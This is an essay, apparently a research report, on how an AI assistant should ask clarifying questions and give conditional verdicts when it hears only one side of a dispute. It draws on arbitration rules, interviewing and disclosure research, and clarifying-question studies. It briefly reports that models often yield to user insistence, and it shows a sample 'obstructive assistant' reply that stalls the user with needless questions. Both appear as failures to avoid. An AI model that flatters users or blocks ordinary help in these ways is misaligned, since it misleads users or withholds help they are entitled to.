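A police interviewer may tell a witness that there is no time limit and ask for as much detail as possible, but someone who types two sentences to an assistant expects an answer almost at once. The assistant may have room for only one open question and one specific one, and it can often put the summary in the same message as the verdict. Too many questions, or questions that sound disbelieving, could make the user leave, which a suspect in custody can't do.

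The user's first message already serves as the free account, so asking them to "tell me everything that happened" may only produce a longer version of the same complaint. An open question about a topic the message left out is usually a better way to begin. The first message also differs from spoken recall because the user could edit it before sending. The assistant can't hear a pause or see someone hesitate, but this matters less than it might seem because people are bad at detecting lies from behaviour. Text also has some advantages, since the assistant cannot interrupt the user and the user can check old messages before answering.

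Police can also compare an account with other evidence and interview the other people involved. An assistant usually cannot speak to the partner, so even a careful interview leaves it with one side of the story.

The experiments on confessions may not predict how users will behave, because they involve people deciding whether to admit their own wrongdoing. The user in the £4,000 case is accusing someone else and deciding whether to mention a fact that would help that person, which makes the user more like a victim reporting a crime than a suspect. Meissner and colleagues excluded interviews with victims and witnesses from their review because such people probably have different motives. Research on the cognitive interview mostly involves witnesses and victims, but it measures how much they can remember, and the user may remember March well.

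## Reaching a conclusion when facts or a party are absent

Arbitrators often decide disputes without knowing everything that happened. The parties agree to let a private *tribunal* of one or more people settle their dispute, and its decision, the *award*, is binding. If a party stops replying or won't produce a document, the tribunal still has to decide. An assistant that has asked about the £4,000 and received no useful answer has a similar problem, although it doesn't have to pick a winner.

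Many countries have based their arbitration laws on the Model Law that UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, adopted in 1985 and amended in 2006. Under the Model Law, a tribunal must treat the parties equally and give each a full opportunity to present its case. Anything one party sends to the tribunal must also go to the other. A court can set aside the award if a party had no proper notice of the arbitration or could not present its case, but not merely because the tribunal got the facts wrong.

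The partner in the £4,000 case has had no chance to reply and may never learn about the conversation. The user can still reasonably ask for advice, since people often discuss absent friends and colleagues, and an assistant's verdict binds nobody. But "Your partner is a thief" sounds like a finding, so the assistant should present its conclusion as advice based on the user's account.

### Issues and the burden of proof

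A tribunal first needs to know what the parties disagree about. Under the Model Law, the claimant states the supporting facts, the points at issue and the remedy they want, and the respondent answers. The International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020), which parties can adopt for their case, encourage the tribunal to tell them early which issues it may regard as material to the outcome. The Prague Rules Working Group's *Rules on the Efficient Conduct of Proceedings in International Arbitration* (2018), known as the Prague Rules, also allow the tribunal to list the facts it considers disputed and the type of evidence appropriate to prove them.

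An assistant does much the same when it tells the user why it is asking about past arrangements. This helps an honest user know what to look for, but it also lets a dishonest user know what to deny. That matters less in arbitration, where the other party can contradict a false denial.

The *burden of proof* lets a tribunal decide even when evidence is missing. Each party usually has to prove the facts they rely on, and the tribunal usually accepts a fact if it is more likely than not. In a claim over the £4,000, the user would have to prove that the partner took joint money, and the partner would have to prove the March agreement. If nobody wrote the agreement down, the partner could lose even if it existed.

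Suppose the tribunal puts the chance of an agreement at 30%, the figure used earlier for an innocent explanation. The partner has failed to prove there was one, so the user wins. If the estimate is sound, three in ten such decisions will be wrong. Parties accept this because they need the dispute to end. A user who wants advice can often wait a day and talk to their partner, so an assistant has less excuse for being wrong that often.

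The burden of proof determines who loses when a fact is uncertain, without establishing what happened. An assistant can keep the two apart by saying "what you've told me doesn't establish theft", which leaves open whether a theft occurred.

### Who looks for the missing evidence

Lawyers disagree about how much a tribunal should investigate for itself. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the parties traditionally gather the evidence and the judge decides between them. Judges in many civil-law countries, such as Germany, take a more active part. A working group of mostly civil-law practitioners wrote the Prague Rules to save time and money by having tribunals manage cases more actively.

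| | IBA Rules | Prague Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Documents held by the other party | A party may request particular documents or a narrow category of them | Tribunals and parties should generally avoid such requests, but a party may ask for a specific document |
| The tribunal's own inquiries | It may request documents, call witnesses and question them at any time | It is "entitled and encouraged" to establish the facts, after hearing the parties |
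| Effect of an unjustified refusal | The tribunal may infer that the missing evidence would hurt the party | The tribunal may draw an inference against the party's case or on the issue concerned |

Both sets of rules let the tribunal investigate, so they differ mainly in emphasis. In a critical assessment of the Prague Rules, Stephens-Chu calls the underlying view that common-law practices cause arbitration's inefficiency "somewhat partisan". Even under the Prague Rules, the parties still bear their burden of proof when the tribunal takes an active role.

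An assistant has to take the lead in seeking evidence, more like a tribunal under the Prague Rules, because the user probably doesn't know what evidence is needed to decide whether there was a theft. The International Bar Association's test for document requests is still useful. A party must describe the document, explain why it matters to the outcome, and give reasons for thinking the other side has it. If the user had already mentioned a loan, the assistant could meet this test by asking, "Is there a text from March about when your partner could have the money back?" The user would be right to object to "Send me all your messages," which fails the test.

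Whether anyone speaks for the other side affects how hard people search for facts. In an experiment that Allan Lind, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker published in 1973, participants played lawyers who could buy facts about a case. Some represented one of two opposing parties, and others investigated for the court. A party's lawyer searched harder than the court's investigator mainly when the early facts went against the client. In the £4,000 case, the early facts go against the partner, who would have the strongest reason to look for proof of the March agreement. An assistant investigating alone may stop too soon, as the court's investigators did.

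The extra searching also skewed the evidence. The side with the weaker case kept looking for helpful facts, so the judge saw evidence that was more evenly balanced than the full set of facts. Hearing both partners therefore would not guarantee an accurate picture, and an assistant shouldn't assume the truth lies halfway between two accounts.

The economist Hyun Song Shin compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures mathematically in a 1998 paper on arbitration. An inquisitorial arbitrator relies on their own investigation, while an adversarial arbitrator relies on what two opposing parties choose to reveal. In Shin's model, the adversarial procedure gives better decisions even if the inquisitorial arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as each party. This is because the adversarial arbitrator can place the burden of proof on the party more likely to have the evidence, which makes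 that party's failure to produce any informative.

This result depends on two informed opponents, so it gives an assistant no reason to believe the user just because nobody has objected. If the partners are still on speaking terms, bringing the other partner into the conversation may be the best way to improve the verdict. The user could send them the assistant's summary and ask what it leaves out.

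### When the other party is absent

Under Article 25 of the Model Law, if the respondent fails to submit a defence without good reason, the tribunal continues the proceedings but must not treat that failure in itself as an admission of the claims. If a party fails to attend a hearing or produce documents, the tribunal may decide on the evidence it has. The claimant still has to prove their case. An assistant should be at least as cautious about the partner in the £4,000 case, because a respondent in an arbitration, unlike the partner, has usually received the claim and chosen not to answer it.

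If the user says the partner has ignored two texts about the money, that is closer to a real default, but it is still weak evidence. The partner may be angry or travelling, or may think the two of them settled the matter in March. The assistant can advise the user to put the question in writing and allow a few days for a reply, but a failure to reply would not prove theft.

Judges sometimes have to act after hearing only one side, for instance when a warning would give the other side time to hide money. In an ordinary case, a lawyer can largely leave it to the opponent to bring out facts that hurt the client. Because there is no opponent to do this in a one-sided, or *ex parte*, proceeding, Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules requires the lawyer to tell the court every material fact they know that it needs for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse".

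*Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that the judge would otherwise depend entirely on one side's lawyer for the facts. A state that adopts the rule can make it binding on its lawyers. The comment to Nebraska's version, *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal* (Nebraska Judicial Branch), adds that the judge has "an affirmative responsibility to accord the absent party just consideration".

An assistant hears only one side of nearly every dispute. Unlike a lawyer at an ex parte hearing, the user has no duty to mention the March agreement and faces no penalty for leaving it out. Most users also lack a lawyer's training in recognising which facts are material. The assistant can partly make up for this by saying that it has heard only one side and asking what the partner would want it to know. Even if the user doesn't answer fully, they will know that the partner's side matters.

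Arbitration also limits what a tribunal can do on one party's word. Under the Model Law, a party can ask for a preliminary order without telling the other party, if advance notice might defeat the order's purpose. The applicant must disclose everything likely to be relevant, must normally provide financial security, and is liable for any harm if the order proves unjustified. The tribunal must tell the other party as soon as it decides and give them an early chance to respond. The order expires after 20 days, but the tribunal can replace it with a longer measure once the other party has had that chance.

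Such orders preserve the situation without deciding the dispute. An assistant can give similar advice. If the user fears that the rest of the money will disappear, the assistant can suggest asking the bank whether withdrawals can require both partners' approval until the two have talked. This restricts both partners equally, and they can undo it within days. Advice to lock the other partner out of the account would be harder to justify after hearing only one side.

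### When silence is evidence

An *adverse inference* is a conclusion that withheld evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. *Adverse Inferences in International Arbitration* (van Houtte, 2009) discusses such inferences both in relation to proof and as a sanction for parties who don't cooperate. An assistant has no reason to punish a user, so it should draw an adverse inference only if the user's silence makes the inferred fact more likely.

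Under the International Bar Association's rules, a tribunal may draw an adverse inference if all of these conditions hold:

1. The other party requested the evidence, or the tribunal ordered it.
2. The party either made no objection in time or received an order to produce the evidence anyway.
3. The party failed to produce it and gave no satisfactory explanation.

The tribunal doesn't have to draw the inference even then. Valid objections include legal privilege, an unreasonable burden and a reasonable likelihood that the document has been lost.

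The user's first message about the £4,000 meets none of these conditions, because nobody has asked about an agreement. Suppose the assistant then asks, "What, if anything, had you agreed about withdrawals?" and the user replies, "That's irrelevant. Is it theft or not?" The question was specific, the user presumably knows the answer, and they have given no good reason for withholding it. The assistant can treat this as some evidence that the answer would weaken the complaint. If the user had instead written, "My solicitor told me not to discuss the agreement," they would have a good reason for not answering, and the assistant could infer nothing from their refusal.

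Economists have a more general argument for treating silence as bad news. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who knows several facts about a product. The salesman can conceal facts but cannot lie, and earns more when the customer buys more. The customer buys more if they expect higher quality. Suppose, for illustration, that quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5:

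1. If every salesman stayed silent, customers would expect the average quality, 3.
2. Salesmen whose product is a 4 or a 5 would gain by revealing it, so they do.
3. Silence now means 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so salesmen with a 3 also reveal it.
4. Silence now means 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so salesmen with a 2 reveal it.
5. Only the worst product is left, and customers treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

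Milgrom's own proof doesn't need these steps. Let m be the quality the customer would expect if they knew all the facts, and s the quality they expect from what the salesman actually reports. The salesman could always reveal everything, so his most profitable report never leaves s below m. But a customer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so s and m have the same average across all products. If s is never below m and their averages are equal, s must equal m every time, so the salesman gains nothing by concealing facts.

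The argument needs strong assumptions. Milgrom points out that the customer must be able to detect concealment, as if they could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The salesman must also know which facts the customer will consider favourable. Neither assumption fits an ordinary user with a complaint about their partner. Unlike the salesman in the argument, a user can also lie.

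Milgrom also considers a customer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the customer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. This looks more like a short message to an assistant. If the user picked their strongest points, "without a word" was one of them. But "we never agreed to any withdrawals" would have been stronger, so its absence could suggest that the user was unable to say it.

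That inference fails if the user never thought about permission. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance of an agreement. Some users realise that permission matters. Those without an agreement say so, and those with one keep quiet. Users who don't realise it matters say nothing about permission either way. If a is the share who realise it matters, the chance of an agreement after silence is:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − a))

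If every user realises that permission matters, silence makes an agreement certain, as in Milgrom's model. If half realise, the chance of an agreement is 46%, and if only one in ten does, it is 32%, barely above the initial 30%. Even these figures assume that every user who realises permission matters would hide an agreement. If they were all honest, silence would leave the chance at 30%.

A specific question changes this, because the user then learns that permission matters. If *a* rises to 0.9 as a result, there is an 81% chance that a user who still avoids the subject had an agreement, under the same harsh assumption about honesty. This is a good reason for the legal rule that someone must request the evidence first. In a chat, though, people also skip questions because they are in a hurry or didn't read the whole reply, so the real figure would be lower. The inference should also be limited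 to permission, since a user who avoids that question may still be telling the truth about the withdrawal.

People can also make too little of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested the theory with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other tried to guess the number, and the first earned more if the guess was high. Players who saw the number revealed high ones and withheld low ones, as the theory predicts. But many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses.

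The players who withheld numbers were also good at predicting how the guessers would respond, so they had reason to think that staying silent would benefit them. An assistant could make the same mistake as the guessers, especially since it rarely learns how a dispute turned out. But every player in the game knew that a low number was bad news, whereas a user who has forgotten a clause in a six-year-old partnership agreement doesn't know there is anything to disclose.

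### Having the parties check the summary

One arbitration service already has parties check an AI system's understanding of their case. The American Arbitration Association and its international division launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that rely only on documents, according to *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Both parties must agree to use it.

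In the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator process, the parties submit their claims and evidence, and the system summarises them. The parties check the summary for accuracy before the system analyses the evidence and drafts an award with citations to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award. The Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that the parties do not see the draft, and reports savings in early testing of 20 to 25% in time and at least 35% in cost.

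Parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator did not properly understand their evidence or arguments, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The summary step addresses this complaint. It also lets a party correct a mistake before the decision, which avoids an argument about it afterwards.

The service remains narrow. In April 2026 the law firm Dechert reported that a simulator producing trial decisions for commercial and construction disputes would be available in June. It also reported that the AI arbitrator would expand to other, unspecified types of dispute later in the year. Akin's *International Arbitration* described the arbitrator as limited to low-value cases at the time, though the association planned to extend it to higher-value claims. Courts may also restrict arbitrators' reliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel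 Canadian decision that set aside an award because it relied too much on AI.

The £4,000 dispute would be a poor fit for the original version of this service because the partners made their agreement in conversation. A documents-only process rules out cases that depend on witness testimony or credibility, according to Mondaq's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived at Least in Some Cases*. An assistant often gets such cases, and no human arbitrator reviews its answer.

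The assistant can still copy the summary step, but a user's confirmation proves less than it would in an arbitration, where the record also includes the opponent's submissions. A user could truthfully confirm that "your partner withdrew £4,000 without telling you" accurately summarizes their message, even though the message leaves out March. So the assistant should ask the user to check both what it has understood and what it still doesn't know.

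### The form of a conditional verdict

A conditional verdict needs four parts:

- **Facts accepted.** The assistant states what it is relying on and makes clear that this comes from the user.
- **Facts unconfirmed.** It names only those that would change the answer.
- **A conclusion on each branch.** Each one answers the user's question and, where useful, gives a next step.
- **What would change it.** The assistant names evidence the user could realistically find.

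Suppose the user has declined to talk about past dealings with their partner and still wants to know whether this is theft. The assistant could write:

> From what you've told me, your partner moved £4,000 out of the joint account without telling you. I don't know whether you'd agreed that they could take money out, or whether the business owed them any. If you had agreed, or they honestly believed they were owed the money, this probably isn't theft, though they should still have told you. If neither is true, it may well be theft, and it would be worth speaking to a solicitor. A record of your partner paying money in, or messages about loans or withdrawals, would help settle it. For now, I'd ask them in writing what the transfer was for, and wait for the answer before accusing them.

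This verdict shows the user that the answer depends on permission and debt, which a hedge would not do. The user can check both without telling the assistant anything they would rather keep private.

The assistant has to keep the number of branches small. Two yes-or-no facts produce four combinations, and four facts produce sixteen, but most combinations lead to the same conclusion. In this case, permission and an honest belief in being owed the money each make theft unlikely, so the four combinations reduce to two branches, one where at least one of these facts is true and one where neither is. If the assistant can't reduce the list to two or three branches, it should probably answer a narrower question, such as what the user should do today.

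The wording should also make it harder for the user to show the partner only the accusation. Keeping the condition in the same sentence as "it may well be theft" helps, though the user can still quote the sentence without it. Putting the innocent explanation first may also help, since the user has probably already thought of theft.

Some users will find any conditional answer evasive, and they have a point if the assistant attaches conditions to everything. It should leave out remote possibilities, such as a bank error, unless the user's story gives some reason to suspect one. It can also say which explanation seems more likely if the facts support that. Here the facts favor one explanation only weakly, because a partner could make an unannounced transfer either to collect a debt or to steal money. The assistant still gives a definite recommendation that the user ask the partner about the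 transfer before accusing them.

### New facts and insistence

When the user adds a fact, the assistant should work out how much more likely that fact would be on one branch than on the other. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

new odds = old odds × P(fact if there was an agreement) / P(fact if there was none)

The ratio on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. When it is near 1, even a fact that sounds striking should hardly change the verdict.

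| The user adds | What should change |
|---|---|
| "They lent the business £4,000 last summer." | The innocent branch becomes much more likely. What remains is whether the loan was due and whether the partner thought it was. |
| "Our agreement says we both have to approve withdrawals." | The partner probably broke the agreement, and the case for theft is somewhat stronger. The partner could still have had verbal permission or honestly believed the money was due. |
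| "They've just bought a new car." | Very little, because people buy cars with repaid loans as well as with stolen money. |
| "It's obviously theft. I know what they're like." | Almost nothing, unless the user can say what they have seen the partner do. |

The assistant should then rewrite the verdict from the updated list of facts. If it only adds a sentence to the old answer, it may keep a conclusion that the new fact has undermined, as the models in Laban and colleagues' experiments did. It should also say what has changed: "The loan makes a difference. I now think this probably isn't theft." If the new fact contradicts something the user said earlier, the assistant can correct its list without accusing them of hiding the fact.

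The user's insistence deserves much less weight. Suppose 80% of users without an agreement would insist that this was theft, and so would 70% of those who had one but had forgotten it or wanted to hide it. If the chance of an agreement was 30% at the start, insistence lowers it to about 27%. Repeating the claim lowers it even less, because every message comes from the same belief. Models often give in to this pressure, even though the user's certainty was not one of the missing facts.

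An insistent reply can contain a fact, though. If the user says, "Of course they didn't have permission, I've told them a dozen times never to touch that account," they are describing earlier conversations that bear directly on the unconfirmed point. The assistant should add this to the accepted facts, marked as the user's account, and revise the verdict towards theft. If the user expresses only certainty, the assistant can ask once what makes them so sure. If they add nothing new, it should keep its conclusion and state it briefly: "I understand why it looks that way. Whether it's theft still depends on what the two of you had agreed."

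Arbitration rules also distinguish new material from repeated disagreement. Under the International Bar Association's rules, a second round of witness statements may respond only to matters the other side has newly raised or to new developments. After the award, the Model Law gives a party 30 days to ask the tribunal to correct errors such as a miscalculation or to decide a claim it overlooked. Disagreement with the result is not grounds for either request. An assistant needs no such deadline and should change its answer even if the user finds the text from March a year later.

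## Keeping questions from becoming an interrogation

A question can improve the verdict and still not be worth the burden it puts on the user. The user has to read it, work out what the assistant wants and type a reply, perhaps after searching through old messages. Sometimes they have to repeat themselves or reveal private matters, including other people's, such as the partner's debts in the £4,000 case. They may take the question to mean the assistant doubts them, or give up and act on their first theory. The earlier calculation counted this burden as 1 point for every question, but it varies a lot between questions and between users.

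### What users think of being asked

In web search, people's reactions to clarifying questions depend on how good the questions are. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2023) gave 89 people search tasks, such as planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. A good question for that task was which of five listed Bellevues they meant. A middling one was whether they wanted Bellevue in Nebraska, and a poor one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

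| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Length of session | Correct results per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 67 seconds | 1.7 |
| Good ones only | 3.65 | 90 seconds | 2.0 |
| Middling ones only | 3.63 | 56 seconds | 1.7 |
| Poor ones only | 3.00 | 69 seconds | 1.9 |
| One at every search, some of them good | 3.32 | 109 seconds | 1.4 |

Asking a question at every search cancelled the benefit of the good ones. A poor first question was also hard to make up for. Satisfaction was 3.04 in sessions where a good question followed a poor one, compared with 3.33 where it followed another good one.

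These differences are small compared with the spread of the ratings, and the researchers report no significance tests for them. Middling questions did almost as well as good ones here, but *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found them harmful. Both studies agree that poor questions are worse than none. Poor questions may do more harm in a chat, because an assistant that asks first gives the user nothing until they reply, while a search engine shows its results alongside the question.

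People with health worries were more patient with questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, interviewed people who used Google's experimental assistants for their own medical questions. Eight of the first ten preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. In the next round, the assistant put its questions inside longer answers, and only one person in ten answered them directly, while another said they were "just questions for me to ask myself."

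The researchers then displayed the best answer so far in one column and the questions in another. In a test with 130 people, this version scored higher than ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash on helpfulness and on fitting the person's situation. But when people compared the two directly, they had no clear preference about which to use next time. The new version changed both the layout and the questioning, so the test can't show which change helped. People expect questions about symptoms because doctors ask them, but someone who wants to hear that their partner is a thief may be less patient with questions.

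A few easy questions don't seem to bother people much. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, where the assistant asked two multiple-choice questions, only 17% of people agreed that answering took extra effort. The questions also saved some work later, since requests to change a recommendation for reasons of taste fell from 19% to 11% of replies. Shoppers in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) answered an average of 11.4 questions per product, although some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant.

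All the participants in the search, shopping and everyday-decision studies were paid, so they had a reason to stay that ordinary users lack. The studies are therefore weak evidence of how many people would close the chat.

### Pointless questions are the tiring ones

The number of questions an assistant asks is only part of the burden they place on the user. In tests of customer-service agents, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, gave each question a penalty of 1 point, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable. A question is avoidable if the user has already answered it or can't answer it, if the agent could look up the answer, or if the task doesn't require the answer. A language model scored both added penalties.

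Two people then compared pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher burden score more tiring 75% of the time. Avoidability alone predicted their choice 74% of the time, while the number of words in the questions predicted it only 57% of the time, which is close to guessing. So a short, avoidable question may be more annoying than a long, useful one.

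The researchers also capped the number of questions. Averaged over eight models, the results were:

| Cap | Reduction in cost to the user | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 80% |

The best limit on the number of questions depended on how well the model asked them. At the researchers' example value for users' attention, GPT-6-Astra and two other models did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. Having the agent check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the cost by another 13%.

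A cap on questions can't make an agent ask the right ones, though. In a shopping task where simulated users revealed requirements only when asked, models with no cap discovered just 31% of the requirements. As in VagueBench, the simulated users had no reason to withhold information.

The timing of an assistant's questions matters during a long task. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared coding agents that asked all their questions before programming with agents that could keep asking as they worked. One model succeeded on 30 tasks only when it asked at the start, and on seven only when it could ask throughout. For the other model, the counts were 29 and three. Late questions can also break a person's concentration. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes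 during work on architecture or security.

### When a question sounds like disbelief

People also tell assistants about abuse, harassment and discrimination. Often nobody else saw what happened, and the employer or abuser may hold any records. Demanding proof therefore favours people who mistreat others in private. If the user has already told someone who didn't believe them, "Did anyone see it?" can sound like more disbelief. A user who gives up then may lose their best chance of help, whereas a sympathetic reply in a private chat does the accused person very little harm. On this argument, the assistant should believe the user and leave any investigation to people with the power to carry one out.

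Research on how people react to disclosures supports much of this argument. The University of Washington's *Avoid these phrases when trying to help an assault survivor* describes a meta-analysis of 51 studies of sexual assault and other violence between people. Survivors who received more negative reactions, such as blame, had worse mental health. Attempts to control their decisions seemed especially harmful, even when well meant. The studies can't prove that the reactions caused the harm, and *What Survivors of Sexual Violence Want When Disclosing Their Experiences* (2025) reports mixed evidence on whether kind reactions help. Avoiding blame may therefore matter more than finding especially warm words.

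Negative reactions to disclosure are common. In *Social reactions to disclosure and perceived social support* (2025), between a fifth and a third of victims reported that people had turned against them, for instance by treating them differently. In *Sexual assault* (2021), women whom police had not believed described losing self-worth and trust, and some did not report later assaults. The burden may also be unequal. *The Relationship Between Rape Myths, Revictimization by Law Enforcement, and Well-Being* cites a study in which negative reactions helped explain why survivors from racial minorities had more severe post-traumatic stress symptoms.

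*Trauma-informed* interviewing takes account of how a frightening experience affects a person's memory and behaviour. *I Want to Be Heard*, a study of rape victims' encounters with Swedish police, reports that stress makes it harder to recall details and that people describe an assault better when they feel safe. A gap in such an account is therefore weak evidence against the person giving it. The assistant should be much slower to hold silence against someone here than in the £4,000 case, because fear or shame could easily explain it.

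Even a necessary question can hurt. For *Rape Victims' Perceptions of Quality of Encounters With the Swedish Police*, Rudolfsson, Hammond and Björklund (2024) surveyed 106 women, 74 of whom had reported a rape to the police. Of those who rated questions about their sexual behaviour, 59% found them very intrusive and 48% not at all relevant. Women rated questions about consent very relevant more often than any other kind, at 28%, but the same share rated them very intrusive.

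Only 31% of the women said the officer had explained the questions. These women tended to find the questions less intrusive and less blaming, with correlations of about 0.3. Officers who give explanations may be more considerate in other ways too, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference, but an assistant can explain its questions in one sentence.

Most of this research concerns sexual violence and human listeners, so it can't show how much harm an assistant's questions would do. It is still a good reason not to make someone prove their story before helping them.

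When someone says their partner hit them, the assistant can immediately give them information about medical care, a safe place to stay and a helpline. *Will you be there for me?* reports that survivors value people who listen without judging, offer practical help and let them make their own choices. The assistant can do all of this without deciding who is at fault.

The assistant has a reason to investigate when the user wants a verdict on someone else, such as whether a colleague is a harasser. Even then, it can often help without giving a verdict. For example, it can help the user write a complaint to their employer that describes what they saw and heard and asks for an investigation, which would give the colleague a chance to respond.

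This doesn't fully answer the objection, because some users will take the lack of a verdict as disbelief. The assistant can soften that impression by being specific. "What you describe is the kind of thing a harassment policy should cover" is more supportive than "I can't know what happened", and it remains accurate even if the colleague disputes the facts. Some users will still be disappointed not to hear "I believe you".

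People who abuse others may present themselves as victims. Advice about the user's own safety does little harm in that case. The assistant should be more careful with requests that affect the other person, such as a request for help finding where a former partner now lives.

### Working rules

1. Help first where possible. The user then has something useful even if they never reply. In a dispute, this means help that doesn't assume who is at fault, such as advice to save the bank statements.
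2. Ask the most decisive question first. The user may answer only one, and people in the web-search experiment generally engaged most with the first question they saw.
3. Say why the question matters. This makes it sound less like an accusation, and the user may think of a more useful fact than the one the assistant asked for.
4. Limit the number. One or two questions are a sensible starting point for a dispute in a short chat, since later questions usually add less. The limit is a maximum, and the assistant needn't use it all.
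5. Accept "I'd rather not say". Asking again puts pressure on someone who may be protecting their privacy or another person's. The assistant can give a conditional verdict and stay just as helpful and polite.
6. Never make ordinary help depend on an answer. Otherwise, people have to give up their privacy to get a letter drafted. The exception is help that could seriously hurt someone else.
7. Stop when no likely reply would change the verdict. Any further question would only cost the user time.

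Some evidence suggests that an assistant can cope with unhelpful replies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated users who gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time. With the smaller of two models, when users could correct the answers, REVOIR was about as accurate as a competing method and asked about half as many questions.

### A workplace complaint, badly and well handled

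Suppose a user writes, "Two weeks after I told my manager I was pregnant, she took me off client meetings. She says it's to reduce my workload. I have to reply by tomorrow. Is this discrimination, and what should I say?"

An obstructive assistant might answer:

> I'm sorry to hear that. Before I can help, I need some more information. When did you tell your manager you were pregnant? What reason did she give for the change? How far along are you, and have there been any complications? Have you had any performance problems? Were there any witnesses? What evidence do you have that this was because of your pregnancy? There are always two sides to situations like this.

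The user has already given the manager's reason and said the change came two weeks after the news. The questions about witnesses and performance would fit any workplace complaint, which suggests the assistant took them from a generic list. The assistant doesn't need medical details to answer either of the user's questions. It avoids taking a position in its last sentence, and the user still has nothing to send tomorrow.

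Some of these topics could matter later. If the manager blamed poor performance, for instance, it would be reasonable to ask about earlier reviews. But she has blamed workload, so the assistant should start there:

> That sounds worrying, especially with a reply due tomorrow. You don't have to decide whether it's discrimination before you answer. You could write: "Thank you for explaining. I'd like to keep attending client meetings. Could you tell me in writing when you decided this, why it applies to me, and when we can review it?" It would help to keep her reply and note the dates. If she took you off the meetings because you're pregnant, that is likely to be discrimination, even if she meant to be kind. The timing is a reason to take that seriously. It's less likely if she had already planned the change, or made it for other people with similar workloads. Do you know whether she has taken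 anyone else off client meetings? That would help show whether workload explains it. If you don't know or would rather not say, you can still send the message.

This reply gives the user a message to send that also lets the manager explain. It takes a position based on the facts so far and includes one question whose answer could change that position. The manager's explanation is more believable if three colleagues with similar workloads lost their meetings in the same week, and less believable if nobody else did, though she could still have had another reason.

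If the user had instead pasted a message from the manager saying "You're pregnant, so I don't want you seeing clients", the assistant wouldn't need to ask about colleagues. It could say that this looks like discrimination and help the user challenge the decision.

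## Training data: cases with hidden facts

To train an assistant to investigate, developers need examples in which a question was worth asking. Ordinary preference data contains few of them because raters usually compare single replies. A question looks unfinished next to a verdict when raters can't see how the user would have answered it.

### Why ratings discourage questions

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues found signs of this bias in UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset (*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, 2023). Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. The researchers counted every question, including those that only offered more help, so this is only a rough measure of how raters treat clarifying questions.

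They also trained Mistral 7B in two stages to test what such data does to a model, and compared its replies with those of human supporters in the same emotional support conversations. Fine-tuning on example conversations had no measurable effect on whether the model asked questions where the humans did. Preference training on UltraFeedback made the match steadily worse, with a correlation of −0.78 between the amount of training and agreement on clarifying questions. Models that other researchers had trained on real people's ratings also got worse, so the problem is not limited to synthetic data.

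When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where needed, the share of its replies with follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%, but the model was still poor at choosing when to ask them.

### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, judge a model's reply only after the conversation has continued. Several simulated users send the same message but want different answers. If the model asks a question, each user replies, and the model then answers each one. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. They score an immediate answer the same way and prefer it in a tie, so that the model does not learn to ask needless questions.

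Suppose ten simulated users send the £4,000 message, and three of them have an agreement like the one in March. Saying "theft" at once is right for seven. Asking a question that brings out the agreement allows a right answer for all ten, so it is the better reply. If none of them had an agreement, both replies would be right for all ten, and the immediate answer would be better.

The researchers trained three small models this way on short factual questions, many of which had more than one meaning. When the models always asked before answering, their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than those of models trained with ratings of single replies. Some of the benefit of asking may have come from hints, because the simulated user knew the expected answer and the researchers rejected only replies that stated it outright. Asking helped even when the original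 question had just one meaning.

Models that could choose whether to ask improved less. The researchers report a 3% gain over existing methods in judging when to answer directly. But the Llama 2 version's choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often but at random. The training seems to have taught the models more about what to ask than about when to ask.

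An earlier method, *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), used simulated users to select good questions. It paired everyday requests with invented people to make 25,500 prompts, and trained a model on the questions that made an ideal answer most likely. After two rounds, the model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. Training on the questions alone made it worse at answering. Training on the ideal answers made it invent facts, because the model that wrote them knew things about the user that never came up in the conversation. A dispute data set could cause the same fault if its ideal answers mentioned the March agreement before the user did.

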